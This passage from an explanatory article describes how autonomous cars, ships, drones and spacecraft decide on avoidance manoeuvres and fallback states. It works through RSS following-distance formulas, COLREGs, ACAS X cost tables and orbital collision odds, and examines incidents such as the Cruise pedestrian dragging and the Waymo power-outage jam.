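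On balance, the accidents are evidence for giving a machine a second, different way of measuring distance, especially if it can't stop and wait. They don't show that a camera-only car is bound to be less safe than a human driver. Comparing the safety records of Tesla and Waymo can't isolate the effect of lidar, because the companies also differ in their software, their maps and where they drive. A fair test would run the same car on the same roads with its lidar on and then off, with software properly tuned for each.

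## How the machines choose actions around other traffic

Even a perfect state estimate describes only the present. The car at the crossing may have the woman's position and walking speed exactly right, but whether it should brake depends on what she does next. Traffic law requires drivers to take reasonable care, but a computer needs that standard expressed in numbers. Those numbers always include an assumption about how other people will behave, and choosing that assumption takes most of the judgement.

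### A safe following distance

The best-known attempt for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the legal duty of care and expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. A driver should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. The driver should also take care where the view is blocked, and avoid any accident they can without causing another.

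The first rule becomes a minimum gap between two cars in the same lane:

d = max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B))

- v is the speed of the following car, and u is the speed of the car in front.
- ρ is the follower's response time.
- a is the hardest the follower might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least braking the follower will apply afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking the follower expects from the car in front.

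The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it responds, pessimistically assuming that it accelerates the whole time. The third is its braking distance. The last is the braking distance of the car in front, which reduces the required gap because that car also travels some distance before stopping. If the sum is negative, the max sets the gap to zero.

Take two cars at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The terms are 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, so the follower needs about 43 metres, which it covers in 2.2 seconds. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

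| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 43 m |
| The car in front can brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| The follower takes 1 second to respond | 63 m |
| The follower always brakes at 8 m/s² | 14 m |
| The car in front stops instantly | 68 m |

Most of the 43 metres comes from assuming that the follower brakes only half as hard as the car in front. A developer could shrink the gap to 14 metres by committing the car to brake at 8 m/s², but the guarantee would fail on a wet road where the tyres have only enough grip for 6 m/s². In the last row, the car in front hits a stalled lorry and stops at once. A follower 43 metres behind that accelerated for half a second and then braked at 4 m/s² would hit the wreck at about 14 metres a second. If it braked at 8 m/s² instead, it would stop with 4 metres to spare. RSS doesn't require a gap long enough for this case, but it does require the follower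 to take evasive action if it can.

Under RSS, a gap smaller than d is dangerous, and the follower must respond within ρ and keep braking at b or harder until the gap is safe again. In the model, this prevents rear-end collisions because before any collision there must be a moment when the gap first becomes too small, and at that moment the follower still has just enough room to stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this argument with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. The proof depends on the model's assumptions, so the cars can still collide if the car in front brakes harder than B or the follower misjudges the gap.

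A very large B would cover almost every case, but the follower would have to treat every moving car as if it were parked, and traffic would come to a standstill. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. In city traffic, other drivers tend to move into a gap of 43 metres, so a car that follows the formula may have to brake repeatedly.

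A car using RSS calculates a limit on its own acceleration for each nearby vehicle separately, then follows the strictest. The definitions in RSS ensure that these limits never contradict one another, so the software doesn't have to analyze all the vehicles at once, which is convenient in heavy traffic.

### What a hidden pedestrian might do

It is harder to set limits on a pedestrian's movement than on a car's. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a pedestrian standing in a residential street accelerates for at most half a second, at no more than 2 metres per second squared, and then slows at the same rate. Under these assumptions she can move at most 50 centimetres, so a car must be able to stay at least that far from her, but a child who bolts would go farther.

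RSS also covers the case of a child hidden behind a parked car. If the software assumed that someone might dash out from behind every parked vehicle, the car would crawl down every street. RSS therefore lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not suddenly step into its path. The assumed limits on the speed of hidden people can vary with the place, so a developer or regulator could make them stricter near a school, though the mathematics does not determine how much stricter.

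That choice mattered on the morning of 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo uses its own driving software, so the collision did not test RSS. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving away empty at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The car braked but struck her with its front right corner. She reported minor injuries.

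Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB gives no impact speed. Waymo also claims, based on its peer-reviewed model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Waymo's post doesn't show the calculation, but the figure is plausible. If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, braking about a quarter of a second earlier would mean hitting her at 6 mph instead of 14 mph. A computer that is already tracking the gap between two vehicles could easily brake that much sooner than a person.

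However, the comparison takes the situation as given, including the car's speed when the girl appeared. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over every metre. On Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before it reached her, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph, the square of its speed would have been only 225, so the same braking from the same point would have stopped the car before it reached her. This calculation is rough, because real braking builds up gradually, but it suggests that driving 2 mph slower would have avoided the collision. A human who reacted as slowly as Waymo's model assumes, but had already slowed to 10 mph because of the school traffic, would have stopped or nearly stopped.

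So whether the car reacted well is a separate question from whether 17 mph was a sensible speed beside a school at drop-off time. The posted limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, and the NTSB's account doesn't give the car's speed inside that zone. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the regulator's investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The investigation is meant to examine whether the car showed "appropriate caution" under those conditions, which is a wider test than obeying the speed limit.

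Waymo (2022) introduced a model called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict, to compare its cars with people in an imminent crash. The model estimates when such a driver would react. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced a successor, the Reference Driver, developed with Delft University of Technology. It simulates how a competent driver revises beliefs about other road users and chooses between braking and swerving. It can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict, an ability that *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) also stresses. That makes it a much better tool for the question about speed, but Waymo's announcement doesn't apply it to Santa Monica. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can at least examine the benchmark it proposes for its own cars.

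NHTSA also asked Waymo how it maps school zones and works out the speed limits there, but those answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. Both investigations were still open in June 2026. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report published in the Straits Times on 9 November, mentions the Santa Monica case without giving an outcome, alongside a newer query about school buses.

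### Closest approach at sea

Ships have no lanes or brakes, so their navigators work out how close two vessels will come, and when, if neither changes course. Radar sets have done this calculation for decades, and autonomous ships use it too.

Let r be the other ship's position relative to one's own, and w its velocity relative to one's own. After t seconds the relative position is r + wt, and the squared distance is

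r·r + 2t(r·w) + t²(w·w)

where the dots mean "multiply the matching components and add". As t increases, this falls to a minimum and then rises. Its slope is zero at

t = −(r·w) / (w·w)

This is the time to closest approach, and substituting it into r + wt gives the distance at that time. A negative t means the ships are already moving apart.

Suppose an autonomous ship is heading north at 8 metres a second (about 16 knots). Another ship is 3,000 metres east and 4,200 metres north of it, heading west at 6 metres a second. The other ship's relative position is r = (3000, 4200) and its relative velocity is w = (−6, −8), so r·w = −51,600 and w·w = 100. The closest approach comes after 516 seconds, or about eight and a half minutes. The relative position is then (−96, 72), a distance of 120 metres. If each ship is 200 metres long and the software measures from midships, they will collide.

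The result is sensitive to small errors. If the other ship is really travelling at 5.5 metres a second, about one knot slower than the radar estimate, it will pass behind the autonomous ship instead of ahead of it, still less than 100 metres away. The software therefore can't rely on the estimate of 120 metres, passing ahead, to make a fine adjustment. It needs to turn the ship early and by enough to leave a margin.

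The collision regulations (COLREGs) say which ship should do what. Most of their terms still need a number before a computer can apply them:

| Rule | What it requires | What a programmer has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A proper lookout by sight, hearing and all other available means | Which cameras, microphones and radars are enough |
| 8 | Action in ample time, large enough for the other ship to notice | How many minutes and how many degrees |
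| 13 | An overtaking ship keeps clear | Little: the rule defines overtaking as approaching from more than 22.5° behind the other ship's beam |
| 14 | Two power-driven ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard (right) | How nearly opposite their courses must be |
| 15 | When two power-driven ships cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side gives way and avoids crossing ahead | When a distant ship first counts as a risk |
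| 16 | The ship that gives way acts early and substantially | How wide a margin to leave |
| 17 | The other ship holds its course and speed at first, but may act if the first fails to, and eventually must | When to stop relying on the first ship |

In the example, the other ship is about 36 degrees off the autonomous ship's starboard bow and neither is overtaking, so Rule 15 requires the autonomous ship to give way. If it turns 30 degrees to starboard immediately, it will pass about 1,700 metres behind the other ship. If it waits until two minutes before the closest approach, the same turn leaves less than 500 metres, even assuming an instant change of direction, which is impossible for a large ship. An immediate turn of 5 degrees would leave about 400 metres, but the other ship's officer might not notice it. She has to hold course under Rule 17 without knowing whether the autonomous ship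 has detected hers, so Rule 8 requires a turn large enough for her to recognise.

The same software on the other ship should hold its course at first, but at some point it has to conclude that the ship on its port side isn't going to give way. If it acts too early, both ships may manoeuvre at once and cancel each other's efforts. If it waits too long, it may no longer be able to turn out of the way. Rule 17 also requires it to avoid turning to port if it can, because a late turn to starboard by the first ship would then bring the two together.

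The COLREGs can place conflicting demands on a ship that meets two others at once. Rule 17 may require it to hold its course for a ship on its port side while Rule 15 requires it to turn for one on its starboard side. The RSS definitions rule out this kind of contradiction, but the COLREGs were written for pairs of ships and leave encounters among more ships to the bridge crew's judgment.

### The ordinary practice of seamen

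Under Rule 2, a crew that obeys every other rule may still be at fault if it neglects a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by the special circumstances of the case. The rule also lets a ship depart from the other rules when it must do so to avoid immediate danger.

Part of that practice is easy to code, such as the expectation that a ship under way keeps clear of one at anchor. But nobody has a complete list of such customs, and they differ between a fishing ground, a ferry port and an empty ocean. After an accident, courts decide what good seamanship required, using evidence from experienced mariners. A planner could therefore follow Rules 13 to 17 exactly and still break Rule 2, and its designer may have had no way to know beforehand. Software could learn customs from records of ship movements, but it could also learn bad habits from them, and the records usually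 lack the radio calls that explain an odd manoeuvre.

Even deciding which rules apply takes some interpretation. Rules 13 to 17 cover ships in sight of one another, which the regulations define as visual sight. In fog, Rule 19 applies instead, and neither ship has a duty to hold its course. An autonomous ship may track another perfectly by radar but must still determine whether the two are in visual sight of each other.

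One common kind of planner handles vague rules by scoring alternatives. *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance Using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection* (Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, 2016) describes software that simulates a small set of course and speed changes. It penalises each option for collision risk, for breaking the rules and for straying from the planned route, chooses the one with the lowest total penalty, and repeats the process as the situation develops. This lets the ship break a rule when obeying it would be more dangerous, which is roughly what Rule 2 allows, but the relative weights of the penalties are still a matter of judgement.

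Tests at sea have been encouraging but are hard to interpret. *Autonomous Maritime Collision Avoidance* (Kufoalor, Johansen and colleagues, 2020) reports sea trials of a planner of this family in difficult encounters staged with other vessels. In early 2022 a Japanese consortium sent the container ship *Suzaku* on a 790-kilometre round trip between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay, largely under automatic control with a crew aboard. Orca AI, which supplied the lookout system, counted 107 avoidance manoeuvres.

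Crossing Tokyo Bay's traffic is a much harder test than a staged encounter, but a count of manoeuvres doesn't show how many were early enough or how often another ship had to make room. To judge that, an assessor would have to score each encounter from both ships' perspectives, using the same uncertain thresholds the programmer faced. Until several mariners do this independently and mostly agree, "COLREGs-compliant" is better understood as a design aim than a test result.

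### A table of costs for aircraft

Drones share the air with aircraft that may close on them at more than 100 metres a second. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems, to replace the hand-written logic of TCAS, an older system that tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu is for large uncrewed aircraft, and ACAS sXu is for small drones.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a system whose designers assign penalties to bad outcomes and model how aircraft tend to move, rather than writing a rule for each situation. A computer then works out in advance which action has the lowest expected penalty in every situation, starting from the last moment before a possible collision and working backwards.

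In a simplified example, suppose that a collision carries a penalty of 1 and each order to manoeuvre carries a penalty of 0.01. An intruder is ten seconds away, at the drone's own height. If the drone carries on, the chance of a collision is 30%, so the expected penalty is 0.30. If it descends, the chance falls to 5%, and the expected penalty is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. The computer stores 0.06 as the lowest achievable expected penalty from that position. If the two are already at different heights, the drone carries on, with an expected penalty of 0.001.

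One step earlier, at twenty seconds, suppose the intruder is again at the same height. If the drone carries on, the two aircraft have a 50% chance of still being level ten seconds later, so the expected cost is half of 0.06 plus half of 0.001, or about 0.031. If it descends now, the manoeuvre adds 0.01, but the chance of still being level falls to 4%, and the total is about 0.013. The table's entry is therefore "descend". If the intruder were drifting away, so that carrying on left only a 10% chance of being level, the expected cost of waiting would be about 0.007, and the drone would wait without anyone having written a rule for it.

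The real tables cover millions of combinations. In the version that gives only climb and descend instructions, each combination consists of the height difference, the two vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are horizontally close, and the instruction already in force. Including the current instruction lets the designers add a penalty for reversing it. ACAS Xu also has tables for left and right turns. Researchers have compressed these into small neural networks, which they have partly verified by mathematical proof.

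In flight, the software can't determine exactly which entry applies, because its sensor readings are uncertain. For each action, it weights the penalties at several possible intruder positions by the probability of each position, then chooses the action with the lowest total. It can therefore choose an action that is adequate in every likely case over one that is ideal in the most likely case but disastrous in another.

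The table is only as good as the model of the intruder and the penalties assigned to different outcomes. The penalty for a manoeuvre, like a car's braking threshold, sets the trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards. Designers tune the penalties by simulating huge numbers of encounters, but somebody still has to decide how many needless manoeuvres to accept for each collision avoided.

Two aircraft must also avoid dodging in the same direction, so suitably equipped ones coordinate by radio to give their pilots or autopilots opposite instructions, which works only if both aircraft follow them. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS issued an instruction to descend to one crew and to climb to the other. The second crew followed an air traffic controller's order to descend instead, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. An automatic response removes the conflict between pilot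 and controller on the drone's side, but the other aircraft may still have a human pilot or lack the equipment to coordinate.

### Collision odds in orbit

Satellites can't stop or wait, and two of them may meet at a relative speed of 10 kilometres a second or more. But their orbits are predictable enough for operators to foresee most close approaches days ahead. The main difficulty is that operators don't know either satellite's position exactly.

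Operators therefore calculate a probability of collision. They take the predicted miss distance m at closest approach, the uncertainty σ of that prediction (the same in each direction, for simplicity), and the combined radius R of the two objects. When R is much smaller than σ, the probability is approximately

P = R²/(2σ²) × exp(−m²/(2σ²))

For R = 10 metres, m = 200 metres and σ = 100 metres, P is about 7 in 10,000. Many operators manoeuvre when P exceeds about 1 in 10,000, so they would move this satellite. The manoeuvre can be tiny. Changing the satellite's speed along its orbit by one centimetre per second, twelve hours ahead, shifts it by more than a kilometre.

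The formula can give a lower collision probability when the tracking is worse. If the tracking is ten times less accurate, so that σ is 1,000 metres, the probability drops to about 5 in 100,000 and the satellite does not manoeuvre, even though the objects are no safer. The larger uncertainty only spreads their possible positions over a wider area. A low probability may therefore mean either that the satellites will miss each other or that their positions are poorly known, so an automatic system needs a separate check on the quality of its data.

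SpaceX's Starlink satellites plan and carry out avoidance manoeuvres automatically, using a stricter risk threshold than usual. With thousands of satellites, people could hardly approve each manoeuvre by hand. But automation doesn't settle which satellite should move when both can, and orbit has no equivalent of Rule 15. In September 2019 the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite out of the way of a Starlink satellite after the estimated collision risk rose above 1 in 1,000. The two operators had been in contact by email, but SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had kept later messages from the engineer on duty. Two automatic satellites that each respond to an old prediction of the other's path could move towards each other, so operators need to share planned manoeuvres before carrying them out.

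Some spacecraft approach another object on purpose. NASA launched DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, in April 2005 to approach a small satellite called MUBLCOM without human help. (A later, unrelated DART hit an asteroid deliberately.) The craft could not receive commands from the ground, so engineers could not intervene. About eleven hours into a planned 24-hour mission, it collided with MUBLCOM at roughly 1.5 metres a second.

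NASA's public summary of the investigation (2006) traces the collision to the navigation software. DART's estimated position kept drifting away from its measured position, and each time the difference grew too large, the software discarded the estimate and started again from the measurements. But DART's GPS receiver reported a velocity that was wrong by about 0.6 metres a second, so every restart brought back the same error. The repeated corrections wasted propellant. DART also narrowly missed a point it had to pass through before its software would accept full distance readings from its close-range camera system.

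DART had a collision-avoidance function, but it used the same faulty estimates of position and speed, which showed the target 130 metres away and DART backing away from it. The function was therefore not triggered, and a better rule for choosing an escape manoeuvre would have made no difference.

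## What the machine does when it cannot continue

The planners described so far all need working sensors, a working computer, and brakes, motors or a rudder that respond. When one of these fails, the machine must use what engineers call a fallback, such as stopping, landing, holding position or waiting for instructions. The road industry calls the resulting state a "minimal risk condition". This state may still be quite dangerous, because it is only the least dangerous one that the damaged machine can reach.

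### From fault to safe state

Suppose that the main computer of a driverless car fails in traffic at 14 metres a second. The fallback then goes like this:

1. Detect the fault. A backup computer expects a signal from the main one many times a second. When the signal stops, the backup has to wait long enough to rule out a brief delay, and the car travels 7 metres for every half second of waiting.
2. Judge what still works. The backup can steer and brake, but it receives data from only some of the cameras and radars.
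3. Choose a safe state within reach. An empty stretch of kerb 80 metres ahead would be best, but getting there takes about ten seconds of reliable steering. Braking at 4 metres per second squared in the same lane takes 25 metres and three and a half seconds.
4. Get there, while still avoiding everyone else on the road.
5. Tell someone. The car switches on its hazard lights and alerts the company, which sends a crew to fetch it.

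Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that General Motors owned, sorted faults into five "degraded states" by how much driving ability remained. The descriptions below come from an engineering report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator.

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Finishes its shift, then goes for service |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Completes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
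| 3 | A fault that puts normal driving at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system and steers clear of junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its own lane |

A car that has lost more of its functions can reach fewer stopping places, so the worst fault leaves it in a live traffic lane. This scale of responses also depends on the car's software recognising that something is wrong.

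### Where each machine can stop

A stopped car stays where it is, but a ship that loses its engine keeps moving for a long way and then drifts with the wind and current. It can anchor only where the water is shallow enough, and even then the anchor may not hold in time. In March 2024 the container ship *Dali*, with a full crew, lost electrical power as it left Baltimore. The crew dropped an anchor, but the ship hit and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge about four minutes after the power failed. A radio warning from the ship gave police just enough time to stop traffic, but six members of a road crew on the bridge died.

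An uncrewed vessel would have to do all of this automatically or by remote control. Under the COLREGs, a disabled ship shows two red lights, one above the other, to signal that it is "not under command", and other power-driven ships must then keep out of its way. The signal doesn't prevent collisions with bridges or rocks, so the software has to keep enough distance from them before anything fails.

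A multirotor drone can't glide, so it stays up only while its motors turn. A drone with four rotors usually goes out of control when one stops. Having six or eight rotors leaves some margin for losing one. A parachute also helps if the drone is high enough for it to open.

Orbiting spacecraft have the most forgiving fallback, because they can stay in orbit for hours without firing an engine. In safe mode, a spacecraft typically switches off its instruments, turns its solar panels towards the Sun, points an antenna at Earth and waits for instructions. On 4 July 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons probe was due to fly past Pluto, its main computer became overloaded. The software switched to the backup computer, entered safe mode and radioed Earth. Each message took about four and a half hours to arrive, but engineers had the probe ready for science again by 7 July.

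Safe mode would have been useless during the flyby itself, and it can ruin a mission if it interrupts an engine burn. In December 2010 the Japanese probe Akatsuki began to turn out of control while braking into orbit around Venus. Its software cut the burn short, and the probe flew past the planet and took five years to return. Mission designers therefore often restrict safe mode during such manoeuvres and have the spacecraft switch to backup equipment and continue. A lander in descent, like the two that crashed after misjudging their altitude, has no safe state to wait in.

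### The pull-over in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side when a traffic light in San Francisco turned green. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking.

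Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Exponent found no faulty hardware that could have contributed, and reconstructed the sequence from the car's data. Time zero is when the Cruise car first touched the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian. The Cruise car's software does not predict that either will enter its lane |
| −0.78 | She lands face down in front of the Cruise car |
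| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer right, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.8 | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second and moves off again |
| 5.8 | The software detects a fault in the wheels and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

Exponent thought that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either. But the car then drove on and dragged her. An attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking.

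The car drove on because of two errors. The software chose its response according to which part of the car had been hit, which it worked out from the object's tracked position just before impact. The lidars it relied on detected only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for this side impact it ordered the car to pull over in the outermost lane.

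The car was already in that lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not classify the position as a proper stopping place. The car reached 7.7 mph before it stopped again. It stopped only because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. One camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never recognised that someone was under the car.

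Cruise had designed the pull-over to get a car out of traffic after a triggering event, which is reasonable after a scraped bumper. But a car that moves when it should stay put may crush someone, which is a much more serious mistake than holding up traffic unnecessarily, even though that traffic may include an ambulance. After any impact that might involve a person, the car should therefore stay where it is until it has positive evidence that the space beneath it is clear. The lack of a tracked pedestrian is poor evidence, because the collision can hide the person from the sensors.

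Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driving systems, all with the same defect. The company wrote new software that would have kept the car stationary in this case. It also estimated from past driving and simulation that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At this rate, a fleet that drove as far as Waymo's had by June 2026 would have had between 3 and 27 such collisions.

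### What Cruise disclosed

A fallback includes telling someone what happened, and after a serious crash that includes the regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise handled this, on behalf of Cruise and General Motors, and its report is part of the same 2024 filing. By the morning after the crash, Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging, and more than 100 employees had learned of it before the company briefed officials that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Journalists saw only a shorter video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. According to Quinn Emanuel, the company's leaders were fixated on correcting reports that their car, rather than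 the Nissan, had caused the accident.

California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives a harsher account. It says the footage shown to the department ended at the first stop, the department learned of the car's later movement from another agency, and Cruise supplied the rest of the video only on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed no regulators, could not determine conclusively which video the department saw. But in both accounts, Cruise's staff left out the most important fact, the car's later movement, when they described the crash.

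On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permit, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension also covered driverless testing and had no set end, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Two days later Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead them. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Cruise's written report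 the day after the crash omitted the dragging, and a second report ten days after the crash did not correct the omission. NHTSA had received the full video on the first day, so it is hard to believe that Cruise planned to conceal the dragging permanently. Still, Cruise's admission deserves more weight than the finding of a law firm it had hired. Cruise paid a $500,000 fine and agreed to three years of conditions to avoid prosecution. General Motors stopped funding its driverless taxis in December 2024.

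### A power cut that stopped many cars at once

Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still. Waymo had the opposite problem, also in San Francisco, on 20 December 2025, when a power failure knocked out traffic lights across a large part of the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

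According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a request for a person to confirm its choice before it proceeds. This remote supervisor advises the car but does not steer it. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a sudden burst of requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer, which added to the congestion.

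Requests for help can pile up quickly. Suppose 20 supervisors each need half a minute per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day the cars send 10 a minute and hardly wait. If a power cut raises this to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour 600 cars are waiting. The next car to request help will wait 15 minutes. The stopped cars also get in the way of others, which may then need help too.

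A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat every car as a separate case. Duplicate sensors have the same weakness when one cause disables them all. A company can plan for a car to stop and ask for help once in a thousand trips, but the plan fails if all the requests arrive on the same afternoon.

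Waymo paused its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that normal service had resumed by Sunday evening. Waymo then said it would send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for police and fire crews.

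Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. Reducing them eases the supervisors' workload but removes a check on the car's judgement, so the change is only safe if the cars were usually right when they asked. Waymo can tell from its records how often they were right, but its post gives neither that figure nor the number of cars that stalled. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. That would be a much harder test, since an earthquake could damage roads and cut off the mobile network as well as the traffic lights.

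### An emergency cut-off that failed

Sometimes a person has to trigger the fallback from outside the machine. The Alauda Airspeeder Mk II was a 95-kilogram drone with four rotors, a scaled-down version of a planned racing aircraft that would carry a person. A remote pilot controlled it by radio, so it was not autonomous, but its accident shows how a poorly chosen response to a lost link can prevent the people in charge from controlling the machine.

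On 4 July 2019 a drone flew in front of about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. After 65 seconds it stopped responding. A colleague next to the pilot tried to operate the "kill switch", which was meant to stop the motors, but nothing happened. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, until its battery ran down. It fell into a wheat field 40 metres from occupied houses, and nobody was hurt. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), puts the drone's energy on impact at about 24,800 joules. A blunt object with 140 joules, such as a 5-kilogram weight dropped 3 metres, could kill someone.

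The flight controller was designed to level the drone and keep the motors at their last setting if the radio link failed. The drone had just begun to climb when the link failed, so it kept climbing. The company's documents said it would gradually lose height and crash-land, but that would happen only once the battery was flat, which could take up to eight minutes.

The kill switch cut the flight controller's power by opening a relay, an electrically operated switch that otherwise stayed closed. The drone therefore kept flying if the kill switch's own battery failed, if it lost its radio signal, or if a wire came loose. The company chose this design so that a faulty kill switch wouldn't bring down a working drone. The radio link ran only one way, to the kill switch, so nobody on the ground could tell whether the kill switch still worked until they needed it.

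The AAIB couldn't establish exactly why the pilot lost control, partly because the drone carried no flight recorder. After its own investigation, the company blamed a frequency conflict, probably due to incorrect radio settings. The pilot's transmitter was set to a hundredth of the power the company had used in Australia. Investigators also found the relay and a power lead detached from the kill switch's circuit board. Either fault would have disabled the switch, but the crash may have torn the parts off. The kill switch had passed a test before take-off, and it worked again once investigators reattached the parts.

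The AAIB considered that automatic activation of the kill switch would have been safer. That seems right for this flight, because at the highest speed it reached and the greatest height allowed, the drone would have travelled about 50 metres after losing power, instead of ending up 875 metres away. Over a crowded street, though, cutting the power could be the worst option. Designers can only decide whether the power should cut out automatically if they have considered both a radio failure and a kill switch failure. Alauda's safety assessment rated a radio failure "improbable" and did not consider what would happen if the kill switch failed too.

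### When a drone loses its radio link

Many drones have a better lost-link procedure. If the control signal disappears for more than a few seconds, the drone climbs to a preset height to clear obstacles, flies back to its take-off point and lands. The operator can usually choose a different response before the flight:

- Hovering gives the link a chance to recover but uses up the battery.
- Landing at once suits a drone over an empty field, but not one over a motorway or a lake.
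- Continuing the mission makes sense for a drone that is following a planned route by itself, because it needs the link only for a supervisor to intervene.

Returning home can also go wrong. If the preset height is lower than a nearby crane, the drone may fly into it, and if the drone took off from a boat, the boat may have moved. A drone that flies at 15 metres a second needs a little over two minutes to return from 2 kilometres away in still air, but nearly five minutes against a headwind of 8 metres a second. The software has to reserve enough charge for the slower trip and turn the drone back earlier if the wind picks up.

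Larger drones that share airspace with other aircraft need to respond to a lost control link in a way that air traffic controllers can predict. Their operators plan a lost-link route in advance, and in the United States the drone's transponder sends the code 7400 to identify the problem. Without a predictable response, controllers may have to clear a wide area. The AAIB mentions a 25-kilogram test drone that flew away in Latvia in May 2020 with enough fuel for 90 hours. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga's airport, and the drone was found in a tree 13 days after take-off.

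A drone can return home automatically only if it can determine its position. In another AAIB case, a DJI Matrice 600 reported a "GPS Compass" error and reverted to manual control. The pilot pressed the return-to-home button, but by the time he realised that the drone wasn't responding, it was out of sight. It drifted with the wind until it hit the roof of a house and fell into the garden. The AAIB recommended that commercial drone pilots regularly practise flying without the automatic modes.

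### One fault in four machines

The table shows reasonable responses when each machine loses its main position sensor through an ordinary fault. The errors are illustrative and assume a car at 14 metres a second whose wheel sensors are off by 1%, a ship in an unknown current of half a metre a second, and a drone with no other way to hold its position in a wind of 8 metres a second.

| | Driverless car in a city | Ship near the coast | Multirotor drone | Spacecraft in low orbit |
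|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main position sensor | Lidar matched against a map | Satellite positioning | Satellite positioning | Satellite positioning |
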